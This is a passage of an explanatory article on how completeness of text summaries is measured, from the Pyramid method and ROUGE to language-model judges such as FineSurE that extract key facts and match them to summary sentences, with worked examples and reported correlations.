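# Checking whether a summary is complete: language-model judges that extract key facts and match them to the summary

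## What does it mean for a summary to be complete, and how was this measured before language-model judges?

A summary is complete when it contains the important facts of its source, which may be an article, report, transcript or record. Researchers who build summarizing software have tried to measure completeness for more than twenty years. At first, people checked summaries by hand, or a program approximated the check by counting shared words. Large language models can now do much of the manual work by listing the important facts of a text and then looking for each one in the summary. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) presented the best-known evaluator of this kind, which builds on older ideas about what a summary should include.

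Take an invented source, a notice from a food company:

> Hartwell Foods sells lentil soup in 400-gram tins. In March the company changed the recipe and cut the salt by a fifth. The new recipe contains peanut flour. Labels printed before May do not list it. Shops will refund anyone who returns a tin.

And a summary of it:

> Hartwell Foods changed the recipe of its lentil soup in March. The new soup has a fifth less salt. Shops will refund anyone who returns a tin.

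Every sentence of the summary is true, but relying on it could seriously harm a reader with a peanut allergy. The summary is faithful, because the source supports everything in it, but it is not complete.

Song and colleagues express these qualities as percentages, and Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *UniSumEval*, a collection of human-checked summaries from nine domains, do the same. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without a factual error, here three out of three. Completeness is the share of key facts that the summary contains, a key fact being a short statement of one important piece of information that names at most two or three entities. Suppose the list for the soup notice has four:

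- Hartwell changed the recipe in March.
- The new recipe contains peanut flour.
- Older labels do not list the peanut flour.
- Shops refund returned tins.

The summary contains two of the four key facts, so its completeness is 50%. Conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain at least one key fact. The sentence about salt contains none, but the other two do, so the summary's conciseness is two out of three, or 67%.

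Omissions are harder to check than false statements. If the summary wrongly dated the recipe change to April, a checker could find the error by looking up the date in the source. To notice that the peanut flour is missing, a checker has to go back to the source, decide which of its facts matter, and look for each one in the summary. A summary is meant to leave out less important details, such as the weight of the tin, so a missing fact is not always a fault.

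Completeness therefore has no definite value until someone lists what matters. An allergy charity and a supermarket accountant would list different facts from the same notice, so one summary could do well against the accountant's list and badly against the charity's. Lee and colleagues point out that people need a thorough understanding of the source to judge whether a fact is important or whether a summary sentence is true. Once a list exists, matching its facts to summary sentences is much easier, because people need only the list and the summary.

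### From the Pyramid method to REALSumm

Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the Pyramid method in 2004 to draw up the list of key facts without depending on one person's taste. *The Pyramid Method*, a later and fuller account by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, observes that people summarizing the same material choose different content, and that their summaries can be equally good. So the method starts with reference summaries by several writers. An annotator breaks these into content units (an older name for key facts), merges units that express the same information, and weights each unit by the number of reference summaries that contain it. The annotator then marks which units a reader could infer from the summary under test, adds up their weights, and compares the total with the highest total possible for the same number of units.

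Imagine that four people summarize the soup notice. All four include the peanut flour and the faulty labels, three include the refund, two include the recipe change in March, and one includes the salt. The summary above gets 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 points for the recipe change, the salt and the refund. The three heaviest units would have given it 4 + 4 + 3 = 11, so it scores 55%. A summary with the peanut flour, the labels and the salt would get 9 of 11 points, or 82%. Both summaries score 50% against the unweighted list of four key facts, which treats a dangerous omission the same as a tolerable one.

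All this takes a lot of human work. The 2008 Text Analysis Conference, a shared test for summarizing systems, used 48 groups of about ten documents, with four reference summaries per group, and annotators had to mark up the output of 58 systems. Most news datasets have only one reference summary per article, so annotators can't count how many references share a fact.

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, adapted the method to that situation. Their dataset, REALSumm, covers 100 articles from the CNN/DailyMail news collection, sampled to include both easy and difficult ones. They collected 2,500 summaries, one of each article from each of 25 systems. Eleven of the systems were extractive (they copy sentences from the source) and 14 were abstractive (they write their own). The researchers wrote the key facts themselves from each article's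 single reference summary, up to 16 per article and about 10.5 on average. Four crowd workers then marked whether each key fact was present in each summary, meaning that they could infer it from the summary's text. For each article, the researchers discarded the marks of the worker who disagreed most often with the majority, which left 7,742 of the 10,000 sets of marks. They then decided each fact by majority vote and counted ties as "not present".

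One of their examples is about a football match. The reference summary yields 13 key facts, and a system's summary contains seven of them, including that Bayern Munich beat Porto, that the score was 6–1, and that the match was in the Champions League. The missing facts include that the aggregate score was 7–4, that Bayern reached the semi-finals, and that Thomas Muller led the celebrations after the game with a megaphone. The summary's completeness is therefore 7/13, or 54%. The megaphone is on the list only because one writer thought it worth including. But with a single reference the facts have no weights, so it counts as much as reaching the semi-finals.

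### Why counting shared words was a poor substitute

For nearly two decades, most research papers skipped human checking and reported ROUGE, a family of scores for the word overlap between a summary and a reference summary. ROUGE-1 compares single words, ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. The version of ROUGE-1 closest to measuring completeness is the fraction of the reference's words that also appear in the summary.

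Counting shared words does not reliably show whether a summary contains the key fact. Suppose the reference is "The new soup contains peanut flour". The sentence "The new soup contains less salt" shares four of the reference's six words and scores 67%, though it doesn't mention peanuts. "Groundnuts are now an ingredient" does mention them, but scores zero because it uses none of the same words.

Deutsch and Roth (2020) measured how much of a ROUGE score reflects shared information in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality of Summaries*. They took the 2008 conference summaries, on which annotators had already marked the Pyramid content units, and traced each word match behind a ROUGE-1 score. On average, only 25% of the score came from matches between phrases that expressed the same unit. This figure errs on the high side because,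 when a word could be matched in several ways, they chose the match most favourable to ROUGE. Stopwords such as "the" and "of" accounted for 54.6% of the score and topic words for 70.6% (the categories overlap). Matches of a verb together with its subject or object, which come closer to matching a statement, accounted for 2.2%. BERTScore, a newer measure that compares words by meaning rather than spelling, got 15% of its score from shared content units.

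However, when Bhandari and colleagues compared eight automatic measures with their human scores in REALSumm, ROUGE-2 was the best at ranking the abstractive systems and at ranking all 25 systems together. When many systems summarize the same news story, the summaries that share more words with the reference evidently tend to share more of its facts too. ROUGE also had an advantage because the human scores were derived from reference summaries. *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) describes a "lexical bias" in such scores, which are higher for summaries closer to the reference and so favor measures of resemblance to that same reference. Even when ROUGE ranks systems correctly, its scores don't show which facts are missing.

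### What a rating from 1 to 5 can show

Language models made it possible to evaluate a summary without a reference summary. In *G-EVAL*, Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the definition of one quality, and had the model write its own evaluation steps. They then gave it the article and the summary and asked for a score from 1 to 5. This judge is holistic, meaning that it gives the whole summary one score without checking listed facts one by one.

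One digit, often 3, dominated the model's scores, and the model nearly always returned whole numbers, so many summaries tied. To fix this, Liu and colleagues multiplied each possible score by its probability and added up the results. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they ran it 20 times and used the frequency of each score instead. If a summary gets a 3 in twelve runs, a 4 in six runs and a 2 in two runs, its final score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.2.

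They tested the scores against human ratings from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), in which experts and crowd workers rated the output of 16 models on 100 news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Consistency is close to faithfulness. Relevance, defined as the selection of important content from the source, is the closest of the four to completeness, though not quite the same. People interpreted that definition differently. One summary in SummEval, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, ends by inviting readers to click for more Manchester United news. Experts gave it an average of 2.3 for relevance, while crowd workers gave it 4.4.

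A rating of this kind is easy to obtain and needs neither a reference summary nor a list of key facts. Averaged over many summaries, it can help rank systems, but it doesn't show what a summary is missing. The G-Eval prompt includes a step for identifying the article's key points, but the model doesn't output a list of them, so readers can't see which points it looked for. Song and colleagues give an example in which a summary contains eight of ten key facts identified by humans, yet G-Eval rates its completeness at 2 out of 5, a score that doesn't indicate which two facts are missing. They chose this example to promote a rival method, so it doesn't show how often such mismatches occur.

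Liu and colleagues also found that their own system gave higher average scores to summaries by GPT-3.5 than to those by professional writers, even on the articles where human judges preferred the writers' work.

### How researchers measure agreement

To evaluate an automatic judge, researchers compare its scores with human ones, usually by correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the two sets of scores come to lying on a straight line. A value of 1 means a perfect rising line, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect falling line. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so only the order counts. Suppose people give four summaries completeness scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and a judge gives them 50, 55, 60 and 95%. Spearman correlation is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson correlation is only 0.89 because the spacing differs. Neither correlation shows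 that the judge's scores are 15 points too high on average, which matters to someone who wants to accept only summaries above 80%.

It also matters what the researchers correlate. In this made-up case, three systems each summarize two articles, and the figures are completeness scores in percent:

| System | Article 1: human | Article 1: judge | Article 2: human | Article 2: judge | Average: human | Average: judge |
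|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 55 | 65 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 | 70 |

System-level correlation compares only the systems' average scores. The judge ranks the systems C, B, A, as the humans do, so Spearman is 1. Summary-level correlation compares the scores of individual summaries. The judge swaps A and B on article 1 and B and C on article 2, so Spearman is 0.5 for each article. These errors cancel out in the averages. A developer could therefore use this judge to choose between systems, but a hospital could not rely on it to catch the one bad summary in a day's batch.

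An automatic measure can also agree with human scores on individual summaries but not on the ranking of systems. Bhandari and colleagues report that, for extractive systems, MoverScore had a Pearson correlation with human scores of 0.74 on individual summaries and only 0.05 on the ranking of systems. A system-level correlation is also calculated from few data points, since each system provides only one, and REALSumm has 25 systems.

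"Summary-level" correlation has two meanings. Bhandari and colleagues compute a correlation within each article and average the results. Song and colleagues pool the summaries of all articles and compute a single correlation, which also gives a higher result to a judge that detects that some articles are easier to summarize than others. Figures from the two procedures are not directly comparable.

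Human annotators need checking as well, and their raw agreement is misleading because some of it happens by chance. For example, two people might each mark 80 of 100 key facts as present and agree on 80 of the 100. If both had marked at random at those rates, they would still be expected to agree on 68% of the facts (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance. Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of annotators and can be used when some marks are missing. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

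The correction can understate agreement when nearly all the labels are the same, because chance agreement is then very high. Lee and colleagues had this problem when they asked annotators whether machine-proposed key facts were valid, and the annotators accepted 2,509 of 2,673. For that task they reported Gwet's AC1, a related measure that is less affected by such imbalance, and got 0.88. For matching key facts to summaries they kept alpha, which averaged 0.58 over the nine domains. In REALSumm alpha was 0.66, after Bhandari and colleagues had removed the noisiest workers. People given the same list and the same summary still disagree fairly often about what the summary contains, and automatic judges are evaluated against their marks.

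## How does FineSurE compute a completeness score?

In REALSumm, crowd workers searched each summary for each key fact. FineSurE uses a language model to do this. The model receives a list of key facts and a summary with numbered sentences. For each fact, it outputs yes or no and, if yes, the numbers of the sentences that contain the fact. A short program then converts the outputs into percentages.

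Song and colleagues ran their main tests with GPT-4-turbo. They set its temperature to 0, so that it almost always picked the most likely next word, and cleared the conversation before each summary so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They used a separate prompt for faithfulness, in which the model compares each summary sentence with the source and either finds no error or names the type of error.

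### Obtaining the list

By default, people write the key facts. Song and colleagues consider people best suited to this task because priorities differ between fields. For example, a list of key facts for a medical conversation should include all the symptoms and the doctor's recommended treatment, while a list for a sales call should put the customer's problem first.

If nobody has written a list of key facts, a language model can produce one. The extraction prompt contains a text and an instruction to break it down into at most 16 key facts, each as short and clear as possible. It also includes nine sample facts about Kevin Carr, who ran around the world, to show the model how small a fact should be. For example, the samples list that he set off from Haytor, that he set off from Dartmoor, and that he set off in July 2013 as three separate facts, though all three would fit in one sentence.

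The limit of 16 key facts comes from REALSumm. Bhandari and colleagues found no reference summary in their sample that needed more. A longer text could easily yield 40 facts, and the prompt has no rule for choosing which 16 to keep.

### Matching facts to sentences

Suppose a town council publishes a notice about closing a bridge, and this is the list of key facts:

1. Alder Bridge will close on 3 June.
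2. The closure will last ten weeks.
3. Engineers found cracks in two supports.
4. Bus 9 will use Mill Road.
5. Ambulances will take six minutes longer to reach the hospital.
6. The repairs will cost £2 million.
7. The county will pay for the repairs.
8. Residents can object until 20 May.

A summarizing system produces five sentences. The right-hand column shows which facts a careful judge should find in each:

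| No. | Summary sentence | Key facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder Bridge will close on 3 June for ten weeks. | 1, 2 |
| 2 | Engineers found cracks in two of its supports. | 3 |
| 3 | The bridge opened in 1931 and appears on the town's coat of arms. | none |
| 4 | During the work, bus 9 will run along Mill Road. | 4 |
| 5 | The county will cover the £2 million repair bill. | 6, 7 |

The alignment prompt contains the numbered sentences, the eight facts and a two-step instruction. First the model compares each key fact with the summary. Then it decides whether the fact follows from the summary, answers "Yes" or "No", and after a "Yes" gives the relevant sentence numbers. It handles all the facts in a single reply, written in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read. For facts 7 and 8 the reply would look like this:

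```json
[
  {"key fact": "The county will pay for the repairs.",
   "response": "Yes",
   "line number": [ 5 ]},
  {"key fact": "Residents can object until 20 May.",
   "response": "No",
   "line number": [ ]}
]
```

A summary can include a key fact without using the same words. "Cover the bill" clearly matches "pay for the repairs", but other cases are less clear. Song and colleagues' summary with eight of ten key facts, the one that G-Eval rated 2 out of 5, is about a murder case and mentions DNA evidence and an autopsy but no prosecutors. The human verdict was that it includes the key fact "Prosecutors say there is evidence", and the model's verdict was that it doesn't. A strict reader might agree with the model. The two verdicts matched on the other nine facts, so FineSurE gave the summary 70%, compared with 80% from the human marks. Readers can find the disputed fact in FineSurE's output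 and see why the scores differ.

### From answers to percentages

Each match is a link between one fact and one sentence. Let *K* be the set of key facts and *S* the set of summary sentences. *E* is the set of links, so a pair (*k*, *s*) belongs to *E* if the model matched key fact *k* to sentence *s*. Together they form what mathematicians call a bipartite graph: a network with two groups of points, here facts and sentences, in which every link runs from one group to the other. Vertical bars stand for the number of different items in a set. The two scores are then:

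$$\text{Completeness}(K,S)=\frac{|\{k \mid (k,s)\in E\}|}{|K|}$$

$$\text{Conciseness}(K,S)=\frac{|\{s \mid (k,s)\in E\}|}{|S|}$$

Completeness is the number of key facts with at least one link, divided by the number of key facts on the list. Conciseness is the number of summary sentences with at least one link, divided by the number of sentences in the summary. In the example, six of the eight key facts have a link, so completeness is 6/8, or 75%. Four of the five sentences have one, so conciseness is 4/5, or 80%.

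A fact that appears in three sentences counts once towards completeness, but all three sentences count towards conciseness. A summary that repeated the closing date five times and contained nothing else would therefore score 100% for conciseness but 12.5% for completeness, because it would cover only one of the eight key facts.

Because all facts have the same weight, the score depends on how the list divides the information. If the closing date and the ten weeks were one fact, the same summary would contain five out of seven facts, or 71%. If the ambulance fact were instead two facts, one for the delay and one for its length, the summary would contain six out of nine, or 67%. Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same list, or at least from lists with facts of about the same size.

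Conciseness depends on punctuation in a similar way. Joining sentences 3 and 4 with "and" would raise conciseness from 80% to 100%, because each of the four resulting sentences would contain at least one key fact, even though the summary would still mention the coat of arms.

To compare these scores with human ones, Song and colleagues needed marks for both facts and sentences. The REALSumm workers had marked only whether each fact was present, which is enough to score completeness. To score conciseness, Song and colleagues had three annotators mark each summary sentence "yes" if they could infer at least one key fact from it.

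The programmer has to decide how to handle a fact that the model marks "Yes" without giving a sentence number. Under the formula, that fact has no link and does not count, but a program that only adds up the yeses would count it.

### Neither step reads the source

In the automatic variant, the model extracts the key facts from a reference summary. Song and colleagues explain this in a footnote and an appendix, and they begin the extraction prompt by telling the model that it will receive a summary. Their definition of completeness, the inclusion of all key facts "from the input text", suggests instead that the model picks out the key facts from the source.

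Liu, Ding and Henao (2026) describe the procedure differently in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, writing that FineSurE takes its key facts from the source document. But the extraction prompt in their appendix is FineSurE's original prompt, which has a slot for a summary.

The prompt doesn't tell the model to look for important facts. It doesn't need to, because the writer of the reference summary has already chosen what to include, and the model only has to split that summary into separate facts. The human lists of facts in Song and colleagues' tests, which come from REALSumm, are also based on reference summaries, in this case the highlights that accompany each CNN/DailyMail article. A completeness score of 75% in those tests means that the summary contains three quarters of the facts in the highlights. A summary loses no points for omitting something important if the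 highlights omit it too.

The alignment step doesn't use the source either, so the prompt stays short even when the source is long. Checking a summary of a 300-page report takes no more compute than checking an equally long summary of a half-page notice, if the lists of key facts are also the same length. The model also can't mistake something it read in the source for something in the summary.

The disadvantage is that the model cannot detect mistakes in the list. Suppose the council's notice announces a twelve-week closure, but the reference summary's writer misread it as ten weeks. A summary with the correct figure would lose 12.5 points, while one that repeated the mistake would get full marks for completeness. The separate faithfulness check should catch the wrong figure in the second summary, but it would not restore the first summary's points.

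Outside research collections, most texts that people want summarized have no reference summary. A hospital might summarize patient records by machine, for example, because nobody has time to write the summaries. For a fixed set of test records, it could have staff write the key facts, or have someone write reference summaries and let the model extract the facts from them. Writing key facts is slow, but it only has to be done once per record, because the same list can be used to check any number of summaries of that record. Neither method is practical for new records every day.

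Extracting key facts from the source itself is a different task from extracting them from a summary. A model has few choices to make when it divides up a 50-word summary, but it has to leave out nearly everything in a 5,000-word record. If the record were pasted into FineSurE's extraction prompt, the model would be limited to 16 facts and have no guidance on which to choose. Song and colleagues' results for machine-extracted facts don't show how well this would work, because their model never had to make such a choice. Pasting in the summary under test would be even worse, because the model would find every extracted fact in that same summary and the completeness score would always be about 100%.

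In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues kept FineSurE's two stages but had GPT-4.1 extract 20 to 100 facts directly from each document. Under the same formula, average completeness for eight models' contract summaries ranged from 6% to 20%. Most of those summaries were probably not bad, since a short summary can't hold dozens of facts and many of the listed facts were supporting details. A company that had set an 80% pass mark using lists from reference summaries would need a different one for lists extracted from documents.

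### The wording of the prompt

Song and colleagues tried three versions of the alignment prompt with Llama3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. All three ask for a yes or no, sentence numbers and JSON. The basic version puts the task in two sentences. The second version spells it out as steps ("First, compare ... Second, check ..."). The third adds a step in which the model writes one sentence explaining its decision before it answers. These are the correlations with human completeness scores on REALSumm:

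| Prompt | Summary-level Pearson | Summary-level Spearman | System-level Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.891 |
| With steps | 0.775 | 0.747 | 0.881 |
| With steps and a reason | 0.664 | 0.650 | 0.926 |

Spelling out the steps brought the model's scores for individual summaries closer to the human ones, but also asking for a reason undid nearly all of the gain. This is surprising, because language models often do better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning first. Finding a short fact in a few sentences may be too simple to benefit from this, but that doesn't explain the drop. Song and colleagues chose the version that spells out the steps and doesn't ask for a reason.

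The Pearson correlation for the chosen version of the prompt is uncertain. It is 0.775 in the table that compares prompts but 0.755 in the table that compares models, though both should be for the same model and prompt. The other five correlations for this version, two for completeness and three for conciseness, are identical in both tables, so one of the two figures is probably a typo. The ranking of the prompts is the same either way, since 0.755 is still well above 0.664.

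For ranking the 25 systems, however, the last column shows that the version that asks for a reason did best and the chosen version did worst. The differences are small and may be chance with only 25 systems, but a developer who only wants to know which system is better has no reason from this test to avoid asking for explanations, which also make verdicts easier to check by hand.

The test can't isolate the effect of the steps, either. The basic version uses the term "semantic content units" in one sentence and "key facts" in the next, while the other two use "key facts" throughout. Some of the improvement may come from removing that inconsistency. Song and colleagues also ran this comparison with only one model, and a newer one might respond differently.

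### Unusable replies

A program can compute a score only if the model returns JSON that it can read. In 2024 many models often failed to. Song and colleagues report how often each of ten models followed the alignment prompt:

| Model | Usable replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 99.8% |
| Gemma2-27B-Instruct | 99.8% |
| Gemini-1-pro | 99.7% |
| GPT-4-omni | 99.6% |
| Llama3-70B-Instruct | 92.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 87.5% |
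| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.5% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.8% |
| Llama2-70B | 53.7% |
| Phi-2 | 52.1% |

The two Mixtral rows show the effect of instruction tuning, extra training in following instructions. The tuned version gave a usable reply seven times in eight, and the untuned one just over half the time. GPT-3.5-turbo did much better on the faithfulness prompt, where 93.1% of its replies were usable.

The most common failure was a reply that was not valid JSON. Some models returned meaningless text, such as Python code, or nothing. Others returned valid JSON that covered only a few of the facts or sentences.

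Incomplete lists are the most dangerous of these failures, because a program that doesn't check for missing entries will accept them. If the reply about Alder Bridge broke off after the fourth fact, it would contain four facts, each marked "yes". Dividing by the number of facts in the reply would give a completeness of 100%, and dividing by the eight facts on the original list would give 50%, but the correct figure is 75%. A program can avoid both errors by counting the entries in the reply and running the prompt again if any are missing.

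Song and colleagues calculated each model's correlation with human scores using only its usable replies, so the figures for GPT-3.5-turbo leave out about a quarter of the summaries. A model that reliably returns well-formed JSON can still be a poor judge. Gemma2 almost never failed, but its Pearson correlation with human completeness scores was 0.585, well below that of Llama3, which failed on one summary in twelve.

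The same problem can arise one step earlier, when a program asks a model for a summary in JSON and can't read the reply. Song and colleagues treated such a reply as an empty summary and gave it 0% for completeness, 0% for conciseness and 100% for faithfulness, since an empty text contains no false statements. The completeness score therefore mixes formatting errors with missing facts. A summarizer whose readable summaries average 60% for completeness, but which garbles one reply in ten, gets 54%, the same as a summarizer that never garbles a reply but leaves out more facts. Liu, Ding and Henao, who also asked for summaries in JSON, note that getting a valid one often takes several queries.

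### Do repeated runs give the same score?

Even at temperature 0, a language model may give different answers to the same prompt. Song and colleagues scored the summaries three times with FineSurE and three times with G-Eval, the holistic judge that rates summaries from 1 to 5, both running on GPT-4. They then measured agreement among each method's three runs, treating each run as a separate human annotator. For completeness, agreement was 0.853 with FineSurE and 0.799 with G-Eval. For conciseness, the gap was wider, with agreement of 0.908 for FineSurE and 0.759 for G-Eval.

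The comparison is slightly indirect because the original G-Eval has no completeness rating. Song and colleagues used its coherence rating instead in their main experiment, but they don't specify which rating they used for the repeated runs.

FineSurE's smaller scoring steps probably explain part of its advantage. If the model's judgment of one fact in a list of eight changes, completeness moves by 12.5 points out of 100. If a holistic judge's rating changes between 3 and 4, the score moves by a quarter of the whole scale. When a FineSurE score changes between runs, comparing the two replies shows which fact caused it. Repeating the run does not protect against an error that the model makes every time, because a judge that misreads "cover the bill" in all three runs still gives stable results.

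## Who decides which facts are important?

The summary of the Alder Bridge notice scored 75% because it contained six of the eight facts on the list. Suppose a second reader of the notice finds the list too short and adds four facts:

9. Pedestrians can use the footbridge at Quay Lane.
10. Lorries must take the ring road.
11. Shops near the bridge can apply for compensation.
12. The council will report on progress every two weeks.

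The summary contains none of these, so it now has six of the 12 facts and its completeness drops to 50%. A third reader might cut the list to the closing date, the ten weeks, the bus diversion and the cost. The same summary contains all four, so it scores 100% on this list, though none of the readers has made a mistake.

### Where lists come from

People can read the source and write the list themselves, but this is slow. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) timed this work at the 2024 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search systems run by the US standards agency NIST. NIST's assessors took about two and a half hours per question to read the relevant documents and list up to 20 facts that an answer should contain. When they instead edited a list of 30 facts drafted by a language model, they took about an hour.

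Taking the facts from a reference summary is quicker, as in REALSumm and FineSurE's automatic variant, but the list then inherits the reference writer's omissions and errors, which can be numerous. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections of medical consultations with the transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of all discrepancies, minor ones included, were missing facts.

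A model can also extract the list of key facts from the source. Fox and colleagues tested this on consultations they had written themselves, with a list of facts for each. Other models reviewed 30 extractions and passed 27, which together included 646 of the 650 facts on the researchers' own lists. Models rarely miss something that a person would list, but they also list a lot that a person would not, and each superfluous fact lowers the completeness score of a good summary. Fox and colleagues had to add a step that separated core facts from context. Even then, the extracted lists averaged between 25 and 33 core facts, depending on the collection, compared with 24 on the researchers' lists.

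Researchers shorten such lists by having one model propose facts and other models vote on them. Two collections of human-checked summaries use this method differently.

### UniSumEval: propose, prune, validate

Lee and colleagues made the lists for UniSumEval's 225 texts in three steps:

1. GPT-4-turbo reads the source and lists up to 20 key facts. The prompt describes them as essential for a high-quality summary and includes eight samples. Each fact must be brief and add something new.
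2. GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 2.1 and Mixtral-8x7B each read the source and the candidates. For every candidate, they answer whether it is useful for making a summary and give a one-sentence reason. A program deletes candidates that most of the three reject.
3. Three people check whether each remaining fact is significant, correct and relevant. To spare them from searching a long text, a program highlights the 30% of source sentences that most resemble the fact.

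Of the 2,673 candidates that survived the first two steps, people accepted 2,509, or 94%.

The second and third steps can only remove facts. If GPT-4-turbo overlooked the ambulance delay in the bridge notice, neither step would add it. The high acceptance rate is also weak evidence that people would have chosen these facts themselves. Someone who sees "The county will pay for the repairs" may well agree that it is important, but might not have thought of it when listing eight facts.

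Agreement among the people also depended on the kind of text. Lee and colleagues measured agreement for this step with Gwet's AC1, which was 0.98 for government reports and 0.96 for medical literature, but only 0.77 for meetings and 0.67 for science fiction. The findings and recommendations in a report are usually explicit, while readers of a story can reasonably disagree about which events matter.

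The limit of 20 key facts has a large effect on long texts. UniSumEval's how-to texts average 66 words and have 4.2 key facts each, or one for every 16 words. Its government reports average 6,264 words and have 17.8 key facts each, or one for every 352 words. The list for a government report therefore has to leave out the kind of detail that would be included for a how-to text.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same extraction strategy for every domain, and that all facts on a list count equally.

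### MSumBench: categories for each domain

Some of the same researchers tried to fix the first of these problems in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which presents MSumBench, a benchmark with 150 source texts from six domains. Before extracting any facts, they studied existing reference summaries and derived five to seven categories of information for each domain. The categories include the main topic, official statements, counterarguments and future implications for news; research findings, experiments and treatment for medical literature; and opinions, proposals and decisions for meetings. Booking conversations had no reference summaries, so the researchers used the kinds of detail that people had labeled most often in them, such as prices and times.

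GPT-4o then extracts candidate facts from the source, assigns them to categories and drops any that fit none. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B vote on each remaining fact, and the majority decides. A model votes for a fact only if it judges that the fact is useful for a summary, agrees with the source and belongs to one of the categories. The lists average 17.6 facts and range from 5 to 53.

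GPT-4o proposes the facts and is also one of the three voters, so a fact it still supports when voting needs only one more vote. Unlike in UniSumEval, no person checks each fact. The writers of the reference summaries no longer determine which facts are on the list, but their habits still determine which categories exist.

Min and colleagues compared the two methods by using each to list the key facts in all 150 English texts. Two postgraduate specialists in language technology, who did not know which method had produced which list, chose the one that was more useful for summarizing and better captured the essential content. They preferred MSumBench's category-based lists 75% to 25%, though they often disagreed about individual texts (Cohen's kappa was 0.48). An appendix gives 78.3% to 21.7%, and its figures for the six domains average 76.3%, so the exact figure is uncertain, but all three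 show a clear preference for MSumBench's lists. The preference was strongest for medical literature, at 90%, and weakest for meetings, at 62%.

The examiners were not doctors, so the 90% reflects what well-informed outsiders consider essential in a medical paper. They may also have preferred longer lists, which can seem more thorough even if the extra facts are minor. Min and colleagues report that the category method dropped 16.8% of the facts on the generic lists, and that 32.6% of the facts on its own lists were new. At those rates, the method would keep about 83 facts from a generic list of 100 and add about 40, making a list of about 123.

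### Vital and minor facts

The Pyramid method took its weights from several reference summaries. Without references, someone has to assign the weights directly.

Evaluators of search systems have sorted facts by importance since 2003. They use the word "nugget" for a fact that an answer should contain. A good answer must include the vital nuggets, while "okay" nuggets are worth having but not essential. Pradeep and colleagues automated the method for systems that search a large collection of web pages and write an answer of up to 400 words. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and updates a list of at most 30 nuggets as it goes, with the most important first. Given a second prompt, it labels each nugget vital or okay, and a program keeps the top 20. For a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, GPT-4o labeled the fact that they captured slaves and sold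 them to Europeans as vital, and the fact that slavery grew within Africa as okay.

The main score uses only the vital nuggets:

$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

A nugget that the answer only partly supports counts as zero. In the bridge example, suppose the vital facts are the closing date, the ten weeks, the bus diversion, the ambulance delay and the deadline for objections. The summary contains three of these five and scores 60%, compared with 75% on the unweighted list. If the deadline for objections is rated only "okay", the summary contains three of the four vital facts and scores 75% again. Weights can make a score more meaningful, but they also add a second judgment that people can disagree about.

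People and models disagree about which facts are important. NIST's assessors wrote lists from scratch for 20 questions, averaging 13.7 nuggets per question and labeling 59% of them vital. For the same questions, GPT-4o averaged 18.7 nuggets and labeled 70% vital. A good answer therefore had to contain about 13 facts by GPT-4o's standard and about eight by the assessors'.

Pradeep and colleagues measured the consequences with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 if two methods put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. They compared automatic rankings with one for which people edited the lists of facts and did the matching. When they averaged each system's scores over all questions, the fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.887 with the human one. Within single questions, tau averaged only 0.490. It rose to 0.662 when people edited the list and the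 model did only the matching. Part of that improvement may come from the choice of documents, because a model also judged which documents were relevant in the fully automatic version.

Editing a model's draft also gives different results from writing a list from scratch. The automatic ranking had a tau of only 0.727 with the ranking based on lists that people wrote from scratch. Fewer questions had such lists, which makes a ranking less stable, but tau was still 0.826 on an equally small set of questions with edited lists. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the draft may have anchored the assessors, leading them to keep facts they would not have chosen on their own.

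For the following year's conference, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, had several models propose nuggets and GPT-4.1 merge them. NIST's assessors then reworded nuggets, split them or changed their importance. The table shows the scores of two systems on the same 22 questions:

| List of vital nuggets | Matching | Kun-Third | LAS-agentic-RAG-agent |
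|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by people | People | 39% | 37% |
| Edited by people | GPT-4.1 | 48% | 50% |
| Unedited, from documents that people judged relevant | GPT-4.1 | 49% | 53% |
| Unedited, from documents that models judged relevant | GPT-4.1 | 43% | 41% |

The last three rows use the same answers and matching model but different lists. Changing the list alone moves the second system's score between 41% and 53% and changes which system is ahead.

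### Weights in medicine

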